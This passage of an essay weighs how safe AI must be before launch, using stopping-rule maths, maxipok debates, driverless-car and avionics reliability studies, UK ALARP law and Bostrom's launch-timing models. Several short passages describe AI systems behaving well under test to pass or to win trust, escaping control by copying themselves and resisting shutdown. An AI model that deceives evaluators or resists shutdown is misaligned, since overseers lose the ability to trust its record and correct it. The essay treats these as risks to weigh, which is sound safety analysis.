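A searcher who insists on 0.99 has to examine a hundred options on average, which uses up twice the value of a perfect option. Even a standard of 0.96 does no better than taking the first option at random. Small mistakes in setting the standard lose little, but setting it too high loses more than setting it too low by the same amount. A standard 0.1 too high loses 0.05, as much as one 0.2 too low.

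A hundredfold cut in the cost of each look, from 0.02 to 0.0002, would raise the cut-off only from 0.8 to 0.98, because the gap between the cut-off and 1 shrinks with the square root of the cost.

Now let looking be free, but suppose that something may put an end to the search. After each refusal the searcher survives to see another option only with probability *s*, and gets nothing if the search ends first. A rival's unsafe AI could end a search for better alignment methods like this. If the searcher does survive, they see a new option and either take it or go on, whichever is worth more. The better of the two is worth (1 + *z*²)/2 on average, so

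*z* = *s*(1 + *z*²)/2, which gives *z* = (1 − √(1 − *s*²))/*s*.

When the search has a 99% chance of surviving each round, the cut-off is 0.87. It drops to 0.63 when the chance is 90% and to 0.27 when it is 50%. A searcher who refuses everything below 0.99 has about a 50% chance of finding an acceptable option at the 99% survival rate, and about an 8% chance at the 90% rate. Otherwise they end up with nothing, perhaps after turning down several options they would now be glad to have.

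These numbers are illustrations, and it would be dangerous to take them as advice. If "quality" meant the probability that an alignment method avoids catastrophe, a cut-off of 0.87 would have a developer accept a 13% chance of catastrophe to escape a 1% risk in each round of waiting. That result assumes that methods are spread evenly between useless and perfect, so very good ones are rare. If the chance of the search ending in each round were one in ten thousand instead of 1%, the cut-off would rise to about 0.986.

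The same kind of comparison applies in other cases. A person who refuses an option has to compare it with what further search will probably bring, including the chance that it will bring nothing. The possibility that something better exists does not by itself justify refusing.

### How alignment differs from selling a house

Whether a simple stopping rule works depends on the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) treat rationality as a fit between a mind and its environment, and discuss satisficing rules for sequential search as an example of simple rules that can exploit how information is arranged in the world. Searching for alignment methods differs from selling a house in several ways, some of which favour stopping earlier and some later.

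A seller comparing offers can see each price, but a developer has to infer the quality of an alignment method from imperfect tests. Suppose one method in ten is sound, and a test passes every sound method and one in ten unsound methods. Of every hundred methods, ten sound ones and nine unsound ones will pass, so a developer who adopts the first method to pass has about a 53% chance of choosing a sound one. Requiring a higher score will help if unsound methods tend to score lower, but not if they produce AIs that have learned to behave well during tests.

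Simon allowed for options whose value becomes clear only through use. In his example, a creature doesn't know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Trying such an option also provides information, which is a reason to try it sooner. For instance, when OpenAI gave staff limited use of its model for long-running tasks, it learned about faults that its earlier tests had missed. But this is a good way to learn only if the consequences of a bad trial are tolerable, because anything learned from an irreversible failure would come too late to prevent it.

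Simon's original rule is stricter than "good enough" suggests, because it requires an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. An alignment method that works 99 times in 100 and leads to extinction the other time does not meet it. Anyone who accepts that method must also judge that a small chance of an unacceptable outcome is acceptable, and that judgement is not part of satisficing theory.

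Researchers build new alignment methods from old ones, so the options are not independent draws from a fixed range, as they were in the examples above. Later methods may be better than earlier ones, which makes waiting more attractive. But methods may also share weaknesses. If today's methods all depend on human judges rating an AI's behaviour, an AI that can fool the judges may defeat all of them, and developers will learn little from the tenth attempt that they didn't learn from the first. Meanwhile, AI systems grow more capable, so a method that was good enough last year may no longer be. Simon noted that to set the ideal price, even the house seller needs nearly complete knowledge of how likely every future offer is. Developers know far less than that about methods nobody has invented.

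A house seller's search ends when he accepts an offer. If a deployment is correctable, developers who adopt an alignment method can keep looking for a better one and replace the first when they find it. They therefore give up much less by accepting an imperfect method, and their standard can be lower than the formulas suggest. A sovereign AI would not let them replace it, so their choice would be as final as the seller's, and unlike him they would not know what they were getting.

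The aspiration level also needs a floor. Simon observed that people lower their standards when a search goes badly. They are right to do so in the examples above, because the worst possible option is worth 0, the same as finding nothing. But an unsafe AI can be much worse than no AI. If good methods prove hard to find, a developer should expect less from further search, though that difficulty doesn't make a bad method safer. A developer's standard should therefore never fall below the value of going without the AI.

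A standard of proof fits the theory worst of all. The house seller can lower their price from $25,000 to $20,000 and then to $16,000. Someone who insists on a proof of safety can't lower the standard gradually, because a proof with even a small gap doesn't prove the claim. They can choose to prove a weaker claim, but for the original one they must either keep waiting or stop requiring proof.

The decision to wait is unusually sensitive to how soon a proof will come. Suppose that a proved solution is worth 1 and arrives in each round with probability *q*, and that the search survives each round with probability *s*. Waiting is then worth *sq*/(1 − *s*(1 − *q*)). With *s* at 0.99, this comes to 0.91 if *q* is one in ten, 0.50 if it is one in a hundred, and 0.09 if it is one in a thousand. A developer with an unproved method worth 0.8 should wait in the first case and use the method in the other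 two, but few people could say with any confidence which case they are in.

### Good enough as a standard for the future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Someone following the rule scores every future 1 if it is OK and 0 if it is not, much as Simon's house seller scores offers.

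Maxipok therefore accepts any outcome that is good enough, but maximises the probability of reaching one. Someone following it doesn't need to find the one right set of values for an AI if many sets would lead to an OK outcome, but they might still wait a long time for a more reliable method. Suppose another year of research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The rule favours spending the year unless the delay adds at least one percentage point of risk from elsewhere. Deaths during that year that better medicine would have prevented do not change this recommendation.

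William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the Maxipok rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. They imagine a future in which terrorists could build weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If an ordinary surviving future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without this government and 0.95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because the rule includes the one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival but leaves out the 5% loss in value.

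Simon thought a pass-or-fail score was a fair approximation when improvements above the pass mark add little. Bostrom defends maxipok on similar grounds, saying the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three ways to support it.

MacAskill and Assadi consider the argument that any reasonably good civilisation will drift towards the best one. They answer that a permanent dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid ever hearing the arguments. They also consider the argument that there is a limit to how good a world can be. A world of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people seems nearly as good as a world needs to be, and hardly anyone would swap it for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. MacAskill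 and Assadi find this argument appealing, but point out that there is no obvious limit to how bad suffering can get, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

The last possibility is that the best use of resources produces over a thousand times more value than nearly all the others, so futures that miss it would be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They add that different groups may divide the future's resources, with only some of them using their share well, in which case the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal.

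These defences of maxipok have very different consequences for alignment. If the value of a future can't rise very high, almost any decent future qualifies as "OK", and developers can be relaxed about the exact values they give an AI. But if only the very best use of resources counts, a future has to be nearly perfect to qualify.

*Better Futures*, a 2025 Forethought essay series by MacAskill, with two essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse, argues that near-best futures are a narrow target. According to *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a defence of the series, its main argument is that most of the future's value is lost through failure to reach a near-optimal future, yet very few people work on reaching one. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve a tenth of its potential if it did. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing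 survival would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right figure, or how to raise it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument surprisingly robust but criticises the excessive speculation about how the future will go. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an April 2026 exchange with Moorhouse, one reader grants that the island is small but thinks society should improve the ship instead of aiming for it. Since the series is pessimistic about reaching the island, the reader would prefer reliable progress towards better waters. Moorhouse concedes there that measuring futures against the best one can mislead, because a future with only a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value might still be vastly better than the world today, and its joys would be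 real.

Missing the best possible future is a different kind of loss from extinction. A developer who would hold out because the target is narrow needs to be very sure of the numbers before risking extinction to avoid missing that future. The Forethought paper supports delaying mainly those decisions that nobody could later reverse. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, suggests adding renewal clauses to major treaties, holding off on dividing up the resources of space, and making international agreements on the timing of AI development. A government could do all of this and still use an imperfect AI that it was able to correct.

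Participants in the thread also disagree about when a pause in AI development would do the most good. One wants it now, so that people have time to work out how to make AIs competent at moral and philosophical questions before the first human-level systems arrive. Another would choose an international pause in two years over one today, because AI could do much of the thinking by then, and guesses that the later pause might be ten times more useful. The case for waiting depends on the search going much faster later and on nothing ending it before then.

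## Waiting for near-perfect safety in engineering

Long before anyone asked how safe AI must be, engineers and regulators had to decide how safe other machines must be before the public could use them. Driverless cars are the closest recent case, because people argued openly about whether to wait until the cars were nearly perfect. Waiting clearly risked more deaths, since more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016 and human error causes over 90% of crashes.

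Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model, which projects US road deaths over several decades. Its inputs include how quickly people replace their ordinary cars, how safe driverless cars are when they go on sale, how fast they improve afterwards, and how much people drive. They compared three rules, which allowed sales once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

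Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* describes a comparison, across 500 possible futures, between introducing the vehicles early and waiting until they are nearly perfect. In the short term, early introduction saved more lives in nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

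In RAND's main example, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of the miles that Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the alternative, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt these cars faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

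A rough calculation gives nearly the same ratio and helps explain it. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, and that the cars' share of traffic and their safety advantage both rise linearly between RAND's dates. Early introduction then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 430,000. The early cars save few lives in their first years, when there are few of them and they are only slightly safer than human drivers. But by 2040 they account for 40% of miles, while under the stricter rule the first cars are only just reaching the road.

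This result assumes that the cars would improve much faster once they were in wide use. Kalra and Groves expected this because the software learns largely from experience of different roads and weather. If they are right, a rule that keeps imperfect cars off the road also slows their progress towards meeting the rule's standard. If developers could instead make the cars 90% safer by 2025 without selling any, the rough calculation is that early and late introduction would each save about 860,000 lives, because the wait would be short and buyers would adopt the better cars faster. Kalra and Groves thought such rapid improvement without widespread use was implausible.

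Misjudging the safety of the first self-driving cars would matter little. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still became 90% safer by 2035, they would cause about 30 extra deaths in their first eighteen months, because few people would be using them while they were at their worst. After that they would start to save lives, and the total saved by 2070 would fall by less than 1%. The same reasoning supports releasing an AI system to a small group first, if the harm from its early faults is proportional to the size of the group.

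Kalra's own caveat was that a crash by even a relatively safe driverless car might cause a public backlash that halted the industry, which she thought could lead to the greatest loss of life of all. If a backlash in 2022 kept the cars off the road until 2050, and buyers then adopted them at the faster rate, they would save only about 190,000 lives by 2070, less than half as many as waiting until 2040 would save. In the rough calculation, early introduction would still do better on average unless the chance of such a backlash was above about 63%. Kalra concluded that the right standard was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Her spouse was president of the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but RAND says that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

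### Who bears the risk

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Phil Koopman agrees that driverless cars do not have to be perfect, but he objects to judging them by total deaths alone. The RAND comparison starts from cars that are 10% safer, while Koopman says that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about its rate of fatal crashes. A software update could also introduce a serious new fault, which would make the earlier safety record a poor guide.

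An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all others and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He thinks hardly anyone would accept this, although 30,000 fewer people die. In a less extreme example, wealthy passengers in driverless taxis face no risk, while pedestrians who cannot afford the taxis face three times their present risk. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022. Tripling that number gives about 22,600, so total deaths would still fall sharply, but the taxis would protect their passengers by endangering pedestrians.

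Koopman's alternative borrows from Simon's theory of satisficing. He sets several thresholds and requires the cars to meet all of them. The cars must be no more dangerous on average than comparable human-driven vehicles, obey the rules of the road, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. They must also avoid the crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, even when somebody else is legally at fault. Once the cars meet every threshold, Koopman sees no reason to wait for something better.

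Such thresholds can lead to more deaths. In the school-crossing example, banning the cars until engineers had fixed the fault would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Many people might accept 2,500 additional deaths during a month-long repair in order to protect children, but a twenty-year repair would mean 600,000. Koopman acknowledges this trade-off, saying that public acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other requirements. His argument is strongest when engineers can quickly remove the fault that concentrates the risk.

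Early release also moves risk between people at different times, as the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini (2025) points out about the RAND study in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list. The first passengers, and the pedestrians around them, take a risk so that later ones can have safer cars. Releasing a powerful AI early would divide people in a similar way. Someone dying of a disease that it might cure has much to gain, while a healthy young person shares the danger and could more easily wait.

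The companies that say early release saves lives also profit from it. Koopman criticises them for claiming success on safety before they have enough data on deaths, and for playing down crashes that were someone else's fault. He also says some supporters accuse anyone who slows the technology down of effectively killing people. The companies may still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

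### The record of driverless taxis

The largest body of such evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that began as Google's driverless car project. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58). Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, so there is no sign so far that they make their passengers safer at pedestrians' expense.

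On these streets, Waymo's cars are ahead of RAND's example, in which the cars don't become 90% safer until 2035. Waymo's total mileage over several years is less than a hundredth of 1% of the about 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. The RAND result depends on the assumption that cars need widespread use to become very safe, and Waymo's record is evidence against that assumption. The cars did still learn on public roads, so the record supports a limited and closely watched release better than it supports selling slightly-better-than-human cars to everyone or keeping cars off the road until they are perfect. Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfection, but says it checks each new version against a set of safety criteria before release.

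The comparison covers only ordinary city streets, without motorways or significant snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo makes the comparison itself, though it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

Waymo's data, which the company called "unequivocal" in September 2026, are far from conclusive about deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, only about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, and a difference of one or two could easily be due to luck.

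### How much testing would be enough

Suppose that a machine fails in each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

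If an adverse event has not occurred in *n* cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its risk at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any *n* above 30. Even after 100 operations without a death, a surgeon's record is compatible with a 3% risk of death.

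The rule explains why it is so hard to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that, to show with 95% confidence that its car does no worse, a developer would need 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the calculation applies only if nobody died and the cars and conditions stayed the same. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, a developer would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

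One reader on the engineers' mailing list called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars instead of 100, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in only 14 years. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a developer could make the case before regulators let the cars onto the roads in large numbers. Putting 100,000 cars on the road is already the large-scale use that the evidence was supposed to justify. Aviation regulators have a similar difficulty when they certify a new type of airliner. They can see that most airliners have turned out to be safe, but they have to judge whether the new one will be an exception.

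Software that controls an aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard than a car does. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is a reasonable demand, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

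By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that its software met this requirement. That is about 342,000 years of continuous testing with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a billion hours without a failure should give only even odds that the system will run for another billion without failing.

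Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers with a single copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

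Repairing faults as they appear does not get around the problem. Butler and Finelli projected how the reliability of one program, whose first six bugs had been found by testing, would grow as programmers removed more. They would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because programmers remove the frequently occurring faults early, leaving the ones that hardly ever appear. During the testing of one command and control system, running time increased nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so testers have to start building confidence again.

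Engineers have other evidence, including formal verification, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it fell short too. For example, suppose a company's development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten. An observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next system will be ultra-reliable too at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

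Some complex systems have nevertheless proved extremely reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time, until a large outage in 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because they had used a great many of them. Only use can produce that kind of record, so a new system can't meet a demand for one before its first use.

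Regulators can still ask for very high reliability. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that their original message still holds, although cheaper computers now allow far more simulated testing. When a requirement is too strict for anyone to verify, they see three honest choices: refuse to use the system, use it while admitting limited confidence in it, or set a looser requirement, at least at first. The last choice is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to engineers disguising it by stretching the evidence.

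The 3/*n* rule requires just as many tests for AI. Suppose a developer gives an AI 3,000 realistic chances to escape human control and it never takes one. The developer can be 95% confident only that the AI would take fewer than one in 1,000 such chances. Even this assumes that the AI behaves in the tests as it would if the chances were real.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers and operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard between perfection and mere adequacy. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949, in the case of a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. It may leave out a precaution only if it can show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

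Suppose a new valve would remove a one in a hundred chance of a death over a factory's life. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £20,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at a price of £50,000. Under the British test, the company might still have to buy it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. If the valve cost £2 million, the company could almost certainly refuse. The law sets no fixed ratio, but regulators expect companies to accept a larger one when the risk is higher.

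In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, added outer limits. It suggested that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, should normally be intolerable whatever the benefits. A risk below about one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator therefore has to do more than a satisficer, who would stop at the upper limit, but can start the factory without waiting for proof that it is safe.

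The attraction of applying this standard to AI developers is that it becomes more demanding as safety methods get better and cheaper. A company that could halve its model's risk with an extra month of testing would have to do so, even if the model already met the minimum. But the standard works best when the sacrifice is money or effort. Suppose that delaying driverless cars for a year would prevent 100 deaths from their faults but lead to 200 more deaths caused by human drivers. If regulators treated the 200 deaths as the sacrifice and asked whether they were grossly disproportionate to the 100 deaths prevented, they might require a delay that killed more people than it saved. When people could die either way, there is no obvious reason to give less weight to the deaths caused by waiting.

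The upper limit is also hard to apply in a race. A 1% chance that an AI kills everyone within a year would expose each member of the public to 100 times the risk the British limit allows. Yudkowsky would accept a far higher risk because he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction. The limit makes sense for a factory because the regulator can remove the danger by ordering the factory to stay shut.

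### Wartime radar and the limits of the precedent

Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar before the Second World War, gave a well-known defence of imperfect engineering. His maxim was to give the armed forces the third best "to go on with", because the second best comes too late and the best never comes.

Britain's coastal radar stations, called Chain Home, used long radio waves, for which engineers already had powerful transmitters, and needed enormous fixed towers. They often missed low-flying aircraft and could not follow raids inland. But they were working when the Second World War began, and in 1940 they gave British fighter pilots enough warning to meet German bombers. Volunteers tracked the aircraft inland by eye, and engineers added a second set of stations to detect low-flying ones.

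This is a good example of correcting a system in use, but it is a single case, and people remember it partly because it worked. The circumstances also favoured using the third best. Britain had good reason to expect a war soon, so a better system that arrived in 1942 would have been little help, and a station that missed a raid left the country no worse off than if it had never been built.

An AI that escaped human control could leave people much worse off than they would be without AI. Even driverless cars, which sometimes kill people who would otherwise have lived, are a limited guide to this danger. A crash usually harms only the few people nearby. Cars in a fleet share software, so one bad update could cause the same fault in thousands of them, but the company could still take them off the road. People might be unable to stop an AI that was copying itself between computers and resisting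 shutdown.

Crashes are also visible because they leave damaged cars and injured people, and US regulators require companies to report them. Engineers can then work out what went wrong and change the software. A scheming AI, unlike a car, might behave well at first to win its makers' trust, in which case a long record of good behaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety than the same record from a car.

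Finally, society survives even a very bad crash. The RAND model adds up deaths over fifty years, so lives saved in the 2050s can make up for lives lost in the 2020s. If an early failure killed everyone, there would be no lives left to save later. British regulators already treat large accidents more strictly than small ones. In its 2001 guidance, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at once should be intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, but there is no agreed threshold for an accident that kills everyone.

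Many uses of AI are still much more like driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. Hospitals can also measure the error rate of the people who read medical scans, and most mistakes by an AI that replaced them would harm one patient at a time. Hospitals could reasonably adopt such an AI once it was clearly better than their doctors, then keep improving it. An AI capable of taking over the world has no human error rate to compare against, and developers could not learn its failure rate by counting catastrophes.

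## How long to delay, without rivals and with them

Even without a measured failure rate, developers can estimate the risk of launching a superintelligence and work out what it implies about when to launch. Binder (2021) gives a simple model for this, which Bostrom (2026) describes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a trade-off between two kinds of risk. Humanity faces the first kind, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, every year it goes without superintelligence, and the second only once, when somebody launches the AI.

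Suppose that the background dangers would destroy humanity at a constant hazard rate *h*. This is the chance per year that they do so, given that they have not done so yet. A launch kills everyone with probability *R*, which falls at a rate *g* as safety research advances, and a successful launch ends the background dangers. If the launch comes after *t* years, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until then multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

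exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *R*).

Waiting reduces the launch risk by *gR* per year. It also brings a chance *h* per year that humanity dies first and loses its chance of a successful launch, which is 1 − *R*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

*gR* = *h*(1 − *R*), which gives *R* = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If *h* is 1%, *g* is 20% and the risk that launching kills everybody starts at 20%, the best time to launch is after about 7 years, when the risk is down to 4.8%. The chance of a good outcome is then 89%, against 80% for launching at once. Holding out for a risk of 0.1% would take about 26 years and give a 77% chance, which is worse than launching at once.

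The best delay depends heavily on *h*, the background hazard, which nobody knows. If *h* is 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the best time to launch is after 18 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.5%. The model also assumes that safety research keeps cutting the launch risk by the same proportion every year. If that proportion were 4% or less, there would be no reason to wait in the first example, because each year of delay would add more background risk than it removed from the launch.

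People who care mainly about their own survival will use a higher hazard rate than humanity as a whole should. A government that put its chance of destruction by an enemy at 5% a year would launch a superintelligence at once, even at a 20% risk, if it thought the AI would protect it. A published safety technique that cut the risk from 30% to 15% would therefore lead that government to launch while the risk was still far above the 4.8% threshold that would be best for everyone.

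### If only people alive today count

Bostrom also uses a higher hazard rate in his paper, because he asks how long people now alive can expect to live. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

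He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

This threshold depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, developing it would increase life expectancy only if the risk were 33% or less.

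When waiting makes the launch safer, the threshold is much lower. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. On Bostrom's assumptions, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when

*R* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*).

This is close to Binder's formula, but with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction risk. The table gives this threshold for several rates of safety progress, along with some waiting times Bostrom calculates.

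| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
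| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die while they wait and gain little safety. When it is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are justified at intermediate speeds, when research reduces the risk enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to do it.

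Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people value. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best wait, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the wait is shorter. If each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, people are more cautious. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years under his main settings for these changes. With progress of 1% a year, it ranges from zero to 29 years.

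An average also hides large differences between people. If progress is 10% a year, the formula gives a threshold of about 65% for someone with 5 years left to live and 13% for someone with 60. Bostrom points out that policies giving extra weight to the worst off would tend to favour an earlier launch, because old, ill or poor people have less to lose and often cannot wait.

### Pausing once AGI exists

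Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it does, they can test it under containment and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A launch risk of 20% would fall to about 14% in the first 3.6 months and 10.5% a year later, but five more years would reduce it only to about 8%. The best pause for that starting risk is 1.3 years, which ends when the rate drops to 5% a year. It would be 3.6 months if the risk started at 5%, and 6.3 years if it started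 at 80%.

Bostrom also considers a developer who can choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose it would normally take five years, during which research would cut a 20% risk by 5% a year. If the developer builds AGI at this pace and then pauses for the optimal time, the launch comes after 5.8 years with a risk of about 9.4%. If the developer can skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, the risk is about 10.5%. The second plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is better for people alive today, because 4.5 more years of ordinary deaths outweigh a risk reduction of about one percentage point.

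The case for hurrying to AGI is weaker than the case for pausing afterwards. The case for hurrying assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large if AGI arrived five years early, although researchers would have less time to prepare tests, containment and theories to try out. It also assumes that the developer will pause once it has AGI. A company that had raced to get there might find it hard to keep its investors waiting for more than a year.

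Waiting can also bring information about the risk. Bostrom models a developer who starts out thinking seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. The developer runs a new test each time research has cut the risk by a further fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the AI keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk was 1% when AGI arrived, but 4.9 years if it was 50%.

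The tests can also make the launch riskier. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the later years, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off on average, because the tests stop them from waiting years to launch a system that is already fairly safe. These benefits depend on the tests being informative, and a scheming AI might behave well to pass them.

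Bostrom doesn't treat his results as policy recommendations, partly because real pauses may go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, which would make progress dangerously abrupt afterward.

### Whether to count only the living

Many readers objected that the paper leaves out future generations. In the online discussion, Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he wanted to work out the implications of counting only present people. He thinks this view may deserve some weight alongside others, but he does not regard it as the correct moral view, all things considered. He added that governments come closer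 to benefiting their present citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that the model leaves out much of what even living people care about, such as whether the world ends and whether their children have happy lives. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives could favor less delay as well as more, since people also have parents who may die soon. He left the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis.

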